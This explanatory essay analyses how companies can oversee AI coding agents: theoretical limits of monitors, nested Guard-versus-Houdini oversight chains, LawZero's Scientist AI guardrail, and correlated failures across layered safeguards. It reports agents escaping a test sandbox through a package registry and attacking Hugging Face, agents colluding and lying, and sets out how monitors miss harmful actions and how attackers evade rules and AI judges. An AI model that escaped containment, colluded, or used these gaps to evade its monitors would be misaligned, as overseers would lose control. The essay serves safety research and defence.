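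Pérez-Acle shows that, in the worst case, running programs in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden action if it occurs is about as good as any method can be. If programs may run for at most an hour, any advance check that always gives the right answer will, for some programs, take roughly as long as running them in the sandbox.

However, blocking actions works only if every action passes through the monitor. Kang and Kim describe this as replacing a claim about the agent with a claim about the monitor. Their example is a breach in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks, with its production safeguards switched off, in an isolated environment it had tested and validated. The agents escaped through the registry that supplied their software packages, the only component with some connection to the internet. Roughly 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts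 AI models and datasets, running code on dozens of its production servers and collecting credentials.

The claim about the monitor can be the easier one to establish. If a sandbox has three connections to the outside, engineers can inspect all three, but they must also confirm that the list is complete and matches the system as installed. Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look harmless, and the agents in July used several previously unknown vulnerabilities one after another. A monitor that checks each command separately could miss such a series, so it must also check recent history, which makes its task harder.

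### Settling for a low failure rate

All these theorems concern guarantees. A company might be content without a guarantee if its monitor missed only one harmful action in a thousand, and it would have to measure the miss rate to find out.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that testing does not escape the problem, and constructs a system to show why. The tests cover a finite list of inputs that grows at each stage, and at each stage the system passes every test but is unsafe because it fails on the next input after the list. The construction works because the system's builder knows the tests in advance. If the company instead draws its tests at random after the system is fixed, a system that fails on one input in a thousand has about a 99.3% chance of failing at least one of 5,000 tests.

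Random testing is likely to miss very rare failures. If the system fails on only one input in a million, the same 5,000 tests have about a 0.5% chance of revealing it. Such a rare failure may not matter if it occurs only by accident, but it matters a great deal if an attacker knows the input that triggers it or if the agent can recognise when it is being tested.

Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that programs that defeat a checker are rare unless someone constructs them. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI agent is not a random program. Training can favour behaviour that gets past the monitor, and a capable agent might deliberately look for gaps. Researchers have to measure how often AI overseers miss such behaviour, since the theorems give no rate.

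The company can also let its gatekeeper leave some programs undecided. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper needs only a machine-checkable list containing everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, rather than a verdict on every program. The coding agent might run a few hundred familiar commands freely, while anything else waits for an engineer. Some safe work will always wait unnecessarily, because any list free of unsafe programs leaves out infinitely many safe ones. Most companies can estimate how much staff time this will take and decide whether that is acceptable.

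### The ways out that the tower paper allows

Gumbau Mezquita describes several ways to contain a general AI despite the theorems, and argues that each gives something up.

| Way out | How it works | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding | A rigid monitor surrounds the AI, using rules simple enough that every check finishes. The AI may rewrite itself only in a few approved ways. | The AI cannot make decisions that the rules cannot express, and it loses some ability to improve itself. |
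| Proof-carrying code | The AI attaches a proof of safety before it acts, and halts for a new check after each rewrite. | The AI cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex, and nobody can use it during a check. |
| Bounded planning | The AI plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. | The AI is blind to long-term consequences. |
| Boxing | People cut the AI off from outside networks and from equipment it could control. | The AI can do little except answer questions. |

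The paper also considers a routine close to current industry practice, in which developers certify a system with 99.9% confidence, allow one change, and test again. The tradeoff is the risk of a failure just outside the tests. Adding more layers of AI supervisors doesn't require the supervised AI to give anything up, and Gumbau Mezquita argues that it therefore doesn't contain that AI and only moves the uncertified gap to a higher layer.

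The first step of the tower argument is that an adequate supervisor must itself be a general AI. Proof-carrying code seems to conflict with this step, because the supervised AI does the difficult work of finding a proof and the checker only has to confirm each line. By the paper's own account, this checker remains fast and manageable. The step is plausible if the supervisor can only watch outputs, but a supervisor that can require evidence may be far simpler than the system it oversees.

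The trade-offs also depend heavily on the job. Limiting an unrestricted general AI to a short list of permitted actions would remove most of its value. A coding agent that edits one project and runs its tests loses much less, because it doesn't need most of the forbidden actions. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that whether a particular deployed system will ever do the harmful thing its verifier cannot detect is an empirical question that no general theorem can settle.

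### Judges and the distinctions they miss

Another formal argument does not depend on undecidability, so freezing the monitor or shrinking the problem does not answer it. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes a judge by the distinctions it can draw. The judge sorts everything it might see into groups of things it cannot tell apart, and it must reach the same conclusion about everything in a group. One judge is sharper than another if it draws every distinction the other draws and at least one more.

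One of the paper's examples still works when cut down to four inputs. Each input is a worked solution to a maths problem, with either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer of either 3 or 8. One observer reads only the answer and the other reads only the reasoning.

| Solution | What the answer-reader sees | What the reasoning-reader sees | What they see together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning, answer 3 | 3 | valid | valid, 3 |
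| Flawed reasoning, answer 3 | 3 | flawed | flawed, 3 |
| Valid reasoning, answer 8 | 8 | valid | valid, 8 |
| Flawed reasoning, answer 8 | 8 | flawed | flawed, 8 |

Each observer sorts the four solutions into two groups of two. Neither is sharper than the other, because each notices a difference that the other misses, and together they can tell all four solutions apart. Mahran proves that, in general, adding a monitor helps a team tell more solutions apart only if it separates a pair that no existing member separates. Ten more answer-readers would not do that here, although averaging their votes might reduce careless errors.

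The regress appears when the answer-reader needs a supervisor. Suppose a candidate claims to read both the answer and the reasoning. The answer-reader can test part of this claim, since it can catch a candidate that confuses 3 with 8. It may also notice that the candidate calls one solution valid and another flawed when both have the answer 8 and look identical to the answer-reader. If the labels stay consistent, the answer-reader can infer that the candidate is drawing some further distinction, but not whether the labels are the right way round. A supervisor that called every flawed solution valid and every valid one flawed would therefore look just as good to it.

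A sharper judge could check the labels, but the answer-reader would be no better placed to assess that judge. The chain of judges can be short. With four inputs, the best possible judge tells all four apart, and a series of ever sharper judges starting from the answer-reader reaches that limit in at most two steps. But the answer-reader cannot tell when the limit has been reached. Mahran describes the regress as ungrounded, whatever its length, and concludes that no party can verify that its own supervisor is adequate.

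This is a more realistic worry for the company than the tower theorem. Its engineers may well come to rely on a monitor that detects things in a log that they would miss. They could confirm that it catches whatever they would catch themselves, but by Mahran's argument, they could not tell from reading logs and verdicts whether it is right about the rest.

The argument assumes that a judge looks at each case separately, with no other information. Mahran notes that two solutions shown side by side count as a new input, which the judge's usual groups do not constrain. An engineer who would miss one altered line in a long log may see it at once when software compares the log with an unaltered copy.

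People can also know the right answer because of how they made the test case. An engineer can take a harmless recorded run, insert a command that copies customer data to an outside server, and write down which version is which. Anyone can then check the monitor's verdicts against that record, even someone who could not have found the inserted command. Real outcomes can also show that a verdict was wrong. If a monitor approves a program that then wipes a test database, people can recognise the error without special insight.

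These methods let a weaker party check a stronger one for particular kinds of harm. Planted cases cover only the kinds that someone thought to plant, and checking results helps only when the harm becomes visible in time. An agent that can tell a planted case from real work may also behave differently in each. An engineer can show that the monitor catches 95% of planted data thefts but have no catch rate for a type of sabotage that nobody at the company has imagined.

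## What happens to reliability when AIs oversee AIs in a chain

The company's engineers cannot fully check a monitor that notices things they would miss, so they could try nested oversight, starting with an AI they already trust and working up to one that can keep up with the coding agent. If Gumbau Mezquita is right, nobody can certify such a chain, but a company may only want to know how often one would work. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate that.

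### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Engels and colleagues set language models against each other in games. One model, the Guard, tries to catch or stop another, the Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model gets a separate rating for each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

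Equally rated players each win half the time. A Guard with a 200-point lead wins about 76% of games, and one with a 400-point lead wins about 91%, or ten games for every one it loses.

The researchers then relate these game ratings to general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They assume that a model below some level of ability cannot really play a game, that above this level skill rises in a straight line with ability, and that skill eventually levels off. They tested this on a counting game with a known perfect strategy. The ratings mostly followed the predicted shape, though less closely among the weaker models.

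If the line has a slope of 1, a model that gains 100 points in general ability also gains 100 points at the game. If the slope is steeper for Houdinis than for Guards, evasion gets easier relative to detection as models improve.

### The best length for a chain

A chain of n steps splits the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini into n equal parts. At each step, a Guard faces a Houdini whose general ability is one part higher. If the Guard wins, that Houdini becomes the next Guard.

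Let D be the gap in general ability, and let d be the gap at the game, meaning the final Houdini's game rating minus the first Guard's. Let m_G and m_H be the two slopes. With the first Guard's rating set to zero, the ratings at step j (counting from 0) are

Guard: j × m_G × D/n

Houdini: d − m_H × D + (j + 1) × m_H × D/n.

Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances for its steps.

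For example, if both slopes are 1, the general gap is 400 and the game gap is 0, then the final AI is much more capable than the first Guard overall, but only as good at evading as the first Guard is at guarding. The Houdini's rating minus the Guard's is 400/n − 400 at every step.

| Steps | Guard's lead at each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
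| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 267 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 300 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 360 | 88.8% | 30.6% |

Adding links to the chain makes each step easier, but every step can still fail. Even a Guard facing a Houdini of equal general ability would have a 400-point lead here and still lose one game in eleven. Each link therefore has at least a 9% chance of failing, and beyond two links the added risk outweighs the benefit of smaller steps.

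The best number of steps depends on how strongly the game favours the Guard. If the game gap is also 400, Guards and Houdinis of equal ability are evenly matched, and one step succeeds 9.1% of the time while two steps succeed only 5.8% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best when the two gaps are equal and both slopes are 1. In games that Guards nearly always win, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points of the gap in general ability. For a gap of 1,500 points, that is nine steps.

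Even a well-chosen chain may be far less reliable than other industries require. Engels and colleagues cite a US limit of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of nuclear reactor operation. As a rough comparison, a Guard would need a 1,600-point lead for an oversight step to fail only once in 10,000 attempts.

### Results from four games

Engels and colleagues measured the slopes in four games and calculated how well the best chain would do against an AI 400 points more capable than the first Guard.

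| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success of the best chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote to find the one secret opponent among them | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge reads a three-round debate and decides which side is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer decides whether someone has hidden an unwanted function in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
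| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Guards improve, Houdinis barely do | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than chance, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In the other three games, even the best chain fails at least 86% of the time, and success rates fall further as the gap widens.

A chain can do badly even when the slope is favourable. In Wargames, Houdinis gained little from greater general ability, yet the chain did worst there, presumably because the Guards started so far behind. The steep Houdini slope in Backdoor Code is less alarming than it looks, because more capable models were more likely to produce a program that worked as intended, but their working programs were no more likely to get past the reviewer.

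The percentages deserve little weight. The 14 models scored between 1,103 and 1,377 on Chatbot Arena, so no two were 400 points apart. The researchers extended their fitted lines and assumed that skill would not level off. They also ran most of the experiments in early 2025, on models far weaker than GPT-6 Astra. A company could still use the method by measuring both slopes for its own models on its own kind of work before deciding how many links the chain should have.

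### What the games leave out

The researchers tested single steps and multiplied the results, but the steps in a real chain may depend on one another, for instance if successive models share a blind spot.

The games also measure only whether a Guard catches a Houdini. In nested oversight, a caught Houdini cannot become the next Guard, so the company would have to retrain or replace it and check again. The formula has no term for whether this worked.

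Collusion is missing too. Two debaters could cooperate to mislead the judge, which Engels and colleagues put outside their scope, or a Guard might go easy on a Houdini it was supposed to catch. Bengio's September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes recent incidents in which AI agents did coordinate, toward goals that nobody had specified.

Nothing real was at stake in the games either. The researchers instructed models to play the deceiver, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to take part in Wargames. A model playing a deceiver on instruction might do worse with a real opportunity, since inventing a plan is easier than carrying it out. It might also do better if training had given it a reason to succeed and time to prepare.

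Companies would also have to repeat the exercise for each new generation of models. Engels and colleagues consider the case where one failure means losing control permanently. If each run succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of never having failed drops below half on the seventh run, less than two years in at four runs a year. At a 99% success rate, that takes 69 runs, or about 17 years.

### A first link trusted because it is weak

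All these figures hold only if the first Guard is trustworthy. If the company is 90% sure that it is, and an untrustworthy first Guard makes the whole chain fail, the 57.7% in the worked example falls to about 52%.

An older or smaller model is the obvious candidate. Even if such a model had bad intentions, it would probably lack the skill to plan a deception and keep it up through months of testing. Its good behaviour in tests is therefore better evidence that it can be trusted than the same behaviour from a stronger model.

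Under the formula, a weaker first Guard makes the chain less likely to succeed. Suppose the company replaces the first Guard in the worked example with one that is 200 points weaker, both in general and at the game. The best chain to the same final AI now has three steps instead of two. Each step still has a 76% chance of success, so the chain's chance falls from 57.7% to 43.9%. The weaker Guard is the better choice only if the stronger one is less than 76% as likely to be trustworthy as the weaker one. If the company keeps using an old model as the first Guard, the loss in reliability grows over time, because the gap between it and the newest agents keeps growing.

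### A first link without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build an overseer that people could trust for a different reason. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him as wanting a guardrail "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. If the first link in the chain were that capable, the company would need no intermediate models. LawZero describes its proposed system, Scientist AI, as a possible "trustworthy anchor" for a world of autonomous AI.

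The design centres on a predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. The case for trusting the predictor rests on how LawZero would train it.

An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, including text in which people flatter or deceive others, or protect themselves. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* proposes sorting the training data first. Direct measurements, mathematical proofs and program outputs go in as facts, and nearly everything else goes in as a record of who said what. If a developer has written that a software library is secure, the data record only that the developer wrote this. A predictor trained on the data must separately estimate the probability that the library is secure. It should therefore learn to explain why people write what they do without learning to imitate them.

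The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from some starting assumptions and a fixed body of evidence. Honesty here means reporting those probabilities regardless of their effect. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the evidence is thin.

Accuracy alone would not be a safe goal. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then loses on purpose. To prevent this, LawZero requires that training never reward the predictor for anything that happens after it gives an answer. Developers may not even choose between two versions based on how accurate each was in use, but they can add what happened to the data for a later training run. The predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training would give it no reason to prefer one effect over another.

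This rule may be hard to keep in a commercial product. If a developer withdraws a predictor because customers dislike its effects, then trains a replacement, the developer has selected between predictors by their consequences, even if no training program did so.

Training might also produce a harmful predictor by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that this is very unlikely for harms that require many wrong safety judgments, all pointing the same way. They group predictors by how far their answers are from the target, and prove that

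chance of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ R × C.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply a group's share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short, but the strength of its result depends on R and C, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice. They expect R to be tiny because a predictor is dangerous only if its errors line up, and C to be modest because training contains no signal that points toward harm. Finding many dangerous predictors in one group would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

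They imagine a mental-health chatbot that could do severe harm only if the predictor wrongly approved 10,000 separate replies. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^−20,000. They note that the theorem does not assume independence, which matters because one tendency to underrate a certain kind of conversation could cause all 10,000 errors at once.

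### How the predictor would block an action

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the predictor as a guardrail for other AI systems, which would read their actions, responses and history and block whatever seemed likely to cause harm. The predictor itself only supplies probabilities. Separate code, which people can audit, asks it for the chance of some specified harm if the action goes ahead, and again if it does not. In the formal version, which concerns releasing an answer, the code withholds the answer when

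logit(chance of harm if released) − logit(chance of harm if withheld) ≥ α,

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, and α is a threshold that people choose.

The company could apply the same rule to its coding agent. Suppose the agent proposes a change to the customer database, and the predictor estimates the chance of losing data at 2% with the change and 0.1% without it. The change raises the odds of harm about twentyfold, which is an increase of 3.0 in the log-odds. If the company had set α at 0.69, which corresponds to a doubling of the odds, the code would block the change.

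A threshold on odds can allow large increases in risk. An action that raised the chance of harm from 30% to 40% would multiply the odds by only about 1.6 and would pass, even though it adds much more risk than the database change. Ten approved actions that each multiplied the odds by 1.9 would raise them about 600-fold if their effects accumulated. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the approvals, but they leave the details to later work. Their rule also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is reasonable for a database change but less so for a hospital's computers.

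An earlier version of the idea, proposed in a 2024 paper by Bengio and several co-authors, was more cautious. It would judge an action by an alarming but still plausible explanation of the evidence, so that uncertainty would count against the action. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio reports that experiments on toy problems agreed with the theory. He also asks how to make sure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. An honest predictor does not solve this problem, because it can still make mistakes that an agent could exploit.

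### Objections to the predictor

Some critics doubt that a powerful predictor can remain free of goals. A comment on the LessWrong post *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a sufficiently capable predictor would form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to lasting goals could emerge wherever its model of the world is wrong. Another LessWrong post, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, predicts that Scientist AI will have the same alignment failures as agents.

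Bengio and colleagues reply that hidden goals can do serious harm only by distorting many safety judgments in a consistent way, which they argue is improbable. The predictor also carries no memory from one question to the next, which would make a long-running plan harder. It must also state in words the intermediate claims it relies on and assign each a probability, so an auditor could look for signs of scheming. However, they concede that the predictor might hold beliefs it cannot put into words. The reply is plausible, but it depends on R and C, which nobody has measured.

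The argument also leaves out harm from isolated honest mistakes, which is a more immediate problem for the company. A coding agent may need only one bad approval to delete a database, whereas a chatbot may need thousands to do severe damage. The company would have to measure how often the predictor makes such mistakes, as it would for any other monitor.

The predictor also depends on other parts. Some program has to sort the training data into facts and claims, and an attacker who corrupted that program could change the predictor's predictions. The code that applies the threshold has to work, and someone has to define the harm. Bengio and colleagues call this choice very difficult and leave it to people. All of these parts would belong to the company's trusted core, and an argument that the predictor is honest does not show that the core is intact.

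### How far LawZero has got

Scientist AI is still mostly a design. The 2026 safety paper sets out requirements for the program that sorts the data but doesn't provide a finished method, and it leaves the main assumptions to be tested in later experiments. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and had not settled on a final product, but that its immediate aim was a guardrail companies could attach to existing models. Bengio likewise told the podcaster Wiblin that the short-term application was to improve the monitors companies already use.

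In July, NVIDIA donated computing resources to LawZero for training and evaluating the core components (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero (LawZero, 2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero will also set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

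A company choosing a first link today therefore has to settle for a model it trusts either because the model is weak or because of its record in tests. If the predictor is developed, *AI Safety* (2026) proposes combining it with other controls that are at least partly independent of it, so that a mistaken forecast would not be enough to cause harm.

The predictor also has to remain as capable as the agents it watches. If it doesn't, the gap in ability returns, and the company may need intermediate models again. TRT World quotes Bengio as saying that LawZero hoped to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to provide the resources to train the predictor at the scale of the leading models. Bengio and colleagues make their safety argument for a single predictor and have not yet established whether it holds when several predictors interact.

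## How much protection extra layers add

A company that cannot find one monitor it fully trusts can combine several that it partly trusts. Suppose a rule filter misses 10% of the coding agent's harmful actions and a monitor also misses 10%. If their failures are independent, the monitor misses 10% of whatever the filter lets through, so only 1% of the harmful actions get past both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* considers ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail on the same occasions, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, so a company can learn little about how safe its combined layers are from their miss rates alone.

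Multiplying the layers' miss rates also assumes that every layer sees every action and can stop it alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* illustrates this with assumed figures for an insurer's AI assistant. The assistant's model refuses 60% of the malicious instructions that users type in, an input filter catches 70%, and an output filter catches 50%, so 6% succeed (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5). If the instruction is hidden in a document that the assistant retrieves, the input filter rarely sees it, and 42% succeed. A request for a file that the user has no right to read passes all three layers every time, and only an access check on the file stops it. The two filters also wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests, and every further filter would add to that.

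### The covariance term

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for what happens when failures are not independent. It follows a model of software failure that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Ghanem's case is a builder that writes code and a checker that looks for flaws in it:

chance that a flaw escapes = E[b(X)] × E[t(X)] + Cov(b(X), t(X)).

X is a situation that comes up in use, such as a particular programming task. For that situation, b(X) is the chance that the builder introduces a flaw, and t(X) is the chance that the checker misses the flaw if it is there. E[ ] means the average over all situations, weighted by how often each occurs. The first part of the formula is therefore the ordinary product of the average rates.

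The covariance, Cov, measures whether the two chances rise and fall together. It is positive if the checker tends to miss flaws in the same situations where the builder tends to make them, and negative if each tends to be strong where the other is weak. If there is neither tendency, it is zero, and plain multiplication gives the right answer only in that case.

The same algebra works for two monitors, with each one's chance of missing a harmful action in place of b and t. Suppose 90% of harmful actions are easy to recognise and 10% are hard. Each monitor misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, which averages out at 10%. Multiplying the averages gives 1%, but the monitors jointly miss 3.25% (0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55²), so the covariance adds 2.25 percentage points. This can happen even if the monitors come from different companies and share no code, because, as Eckhardt and Lee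 recognised, having some cases that are hard for everyone is enough to make failures coincide.

The covariance can also be negative, which lowers the pair's miss rate. If the second monitor caught all the hard cases and missed 11.1% of the easy ones, its average miss rate would still be 10%, but the pair would miss only 0.5% of all cases.

Ghanem argues that the covariance increases when AI models share training data, an ancestor model or a training method. A model tends to write code that it would classify as normal, so a closely related model reviewing that code is likely to classify it as normal too. Buying the checker from another vendor only partly fixes this, because vendors train on much of the same public code. This applies directly to AI monitoring because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*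 (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026).

The company could measure the problem with what Ghanem calls the coincident-failure ratio, which is the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws divided by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. A ratio of 1 means independence. If the monitor misses 25% of the flaws the coding agent introduced but 10% of those engineers planted, the ratio is 2.5. Planted flaws are a convenient way to test a monitor that notices more than its engineers do, but in this example they would make it look much better than it is. To calculate the ratio, the company also needs a sample of the agent's real mistakes, found by some means other than the monitor.

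### Rules and AI judges on the same actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different layers miss the same harmful action. The test used 1,119 labelled actions that an AI agent might propose, such as shell commands and database changes. A safeguard should block 560 of them. One layer consisted of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text of the action. The other four were language models acting as judges: Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because it often revealed the correct answer.

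| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate in the test | Effective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 2.06 |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.32 |

The rules and the judge together let through about as much as multiplying their separate miss rates predicts. The two judges together let through almost five times as much as predicted, and their misses had a covariance of about 4.1 percentage points. When one judge missed something, the other missed it too about half the time.

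The last column is Yang's count of effective layers. It converts the joint miss rate of a stack into the number of independent layers that would produce the same result:

effective layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For two layers, g is the square root of their product. For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119, so the count is ln(0.0125)/ln(0.119) = −4.38/−2.13 ≈ 2.06. For the two judges, g is 0.105 and the count is −2.96/−2.25 ≈ 1.32. Two equally good layers that always failed together would score exactly 1. The second judge therefore added about a third of a layer.

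Adding more judges did not help much. Some judges answer "review", which passes the action to a person, so the results depend on whether someone is there to review it. With nobody there, the four judges together missed 19 of the 560 harmful actions, or 3.4%. If the judges' misses were independent, multiplying their miss rates would give 0.03%, which is less than one action. Adding the rules cut the 19 misses to 2.

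Choosing judges from different companies did not help much either. Yang also tested a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on two of the three collections of actions. Together, this judge and GPT-5.5 provided 1.26 effective layers, no more than a pair of Anthropic models did.

A layer's own miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it adds. Suppose the company's monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. If a second AI judge also misses 10%, including half of what the monitor misses, the two together miss 5%. A crude filter that misses 30% would bring the combined miss rate down to 3% if its failures were independent of the monitor's. Yang found that an extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that any team of three judges had let through. In Mahran's terms, the extra rules drew only distinctions that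 the judges already drew.

Nobody yet knows exactly why the judges fail together. Yang estimates that 32% to 62% of the excess comes from hard cases, depending on how difficulty is measured. The rest could come from something the models have in common, but the data are not enough to establish this.

### Unfamiliar cases and attackers

Yang qualifies the encouraging result for rules in several ways. The rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in one of the three collections, which covers areas they were not written for, such as cloud identities and software supply chains. A layer like that can be fully independent of the monitor and still let through about half of the harmful actions the monitor misses.

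The three collections also came from the project that built the rules and had improved them after seeing some of the cases. Yang therefore ran the rules and three judges on 558 risky shell commands from another team. Every layer missed most of them. The rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with one another, but they were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Even on the main collections, Yang found no correlation but could not establish independence with stricter statistical tests.

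Most importantly, nobody in the experiment was trying to get past the layers. An attacker who has read the rules can write a harmful command that matches none of them, and can add text that misleads the judges. The joint miss rate of 1.3% was measured on a fixed set of actions, so it is weak evidence of how often a deliberate attacker would succeed. If an attacker could make 100 different attempts without consequences, and each had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. The company can reduce that chance by halting the agent at the first blocked attempt.

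### Coding agents that make the same mistake

Engineers tested the independence assumption on human-written software long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without consulting one another. The program decided from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million test inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

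Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI, using five coding-agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions. Of these, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

Changing the language or the agent system did not remove the overlap. When two programs in different languages both had faults, they failed on exactly the same inputs more than half the time. Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many of the agents tested the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that would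 contain them.

Combining programs still helped. The researchers formed every possible group of three and let each group decide by majority vote, so a group failed only when at least two members did. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

The improvement came largely from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, not so far above 131. Redundancy works well against a mistake that only one member makes, but voting did little about the shared mistake. The groups that failed at all did so about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419, so nearly all of them seem to have had two members with the same fault.

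The company's stack is somewhat safer than a voting group, because any single layer can block an action and harm occurs only if every layer misses it. But both are vulnerable to a flawed specification. If all the company's monitors use the same written policy on what counts as harmful, and that policy doesn't cover copying customer data into a test system, none of them has a basis for blocking it. Ghanem makes the general point that a checker can only compare something with a stated requirement. Adding more checkers therefore won't reveal that the requirement itself is wrong.

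The problem may grow as models improve. Ghanem cites research by Goel and colleagues, who found that more capable models make more similar errors, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself.

### Alignment methods with the same weaknesses

Developers also describe training as a layer of defence, since a model with no tendency to cause harm leaves monitors less to catch. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares seven methods of training or modifying models to behave well, and examines which of seven conditions could make each one fail.

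Three of the cheapest methods could fail under almost all the same conditions. One rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, another uses an AI to give the ratings, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three could fail as capabilities advance, the first once models far surpass the people rating them, and the other two if capabilities jump suddenly. They could also fail if a model learns early on to pretend to be aligned, if its good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations, or if judging a task is about as hard as doing it. None of them reliably prevents emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. The two that use AI supervisors could also fail if the supervisor colludes with the model being trained. A developer could therefore use all three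 methods as layers and still have little protection against any of these conditions.

A better combination, according to the paper, might be debate between AIs and representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. A model that pretends to be aligned may fool representation engineering, but debate could expose it. Representation engineering does not depend on debaters being honest or on debates being easy to judge. In the paper's comparison, the only weakness the two methods clearly share is that a model's good behaviour in training may not continue outside it. Nobody has yet shown that they work well together in a leading model.

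This evidence is weaker than Yang's. It consists of yes-or-no judgements based on published research, not measurements, and the paper calls the analysis exploratory. Two methods with the same theoretical weakness may still fail on different occasions. But the evidence supports the same policy of preferring a less reliable safeguard that fails differently from those already in place over a more reliable one that fails in the same way.

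### One account behind three layers

The failures discussed so far are mistakes of judgement. Layers can also fail together because someone disables them all, and this is easier to calculate.

Suppose the company has three layers that each miss 5% of harmful actions, and their misses are independent. Together they miss 0.05³, or 0.0125%, which is one harmful action in 8,000. Now suppose that one administrator's account controls all three, and that on 1% of the occasions when the agent does something harmful, an attacker or the agent itself has control of that account. The chance that the harm gets through becomes

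0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 1.01%,

or about one in 99. The shared account has made the system 81 times less safe than the multiplication suggested, and accounts for almost all the remaining risk.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|
| Three layers with no shared account | 0.0125% |
| Three layers under one account | 1.01% |
| Four layers under one account | 1.00% |
| Three layers under one account that is half as likely to be compromised | 0.51% |
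| Three layers under one account, plus a fourth outside it | 0.05% |

A fourth layer under the same account as the others adds almost no protection, however good it is, but placing that layer under separate control reduces the risk twentyfold. Protecting the account better also helps far more than adding another monitor.

The assumed 1% may well be too low. As with a monitor's uptime, the relevant rate is the one at the time harm occurs. An attacker who steals the account in order to cause harm has it every time, so the three layers provide no protection in those cases.

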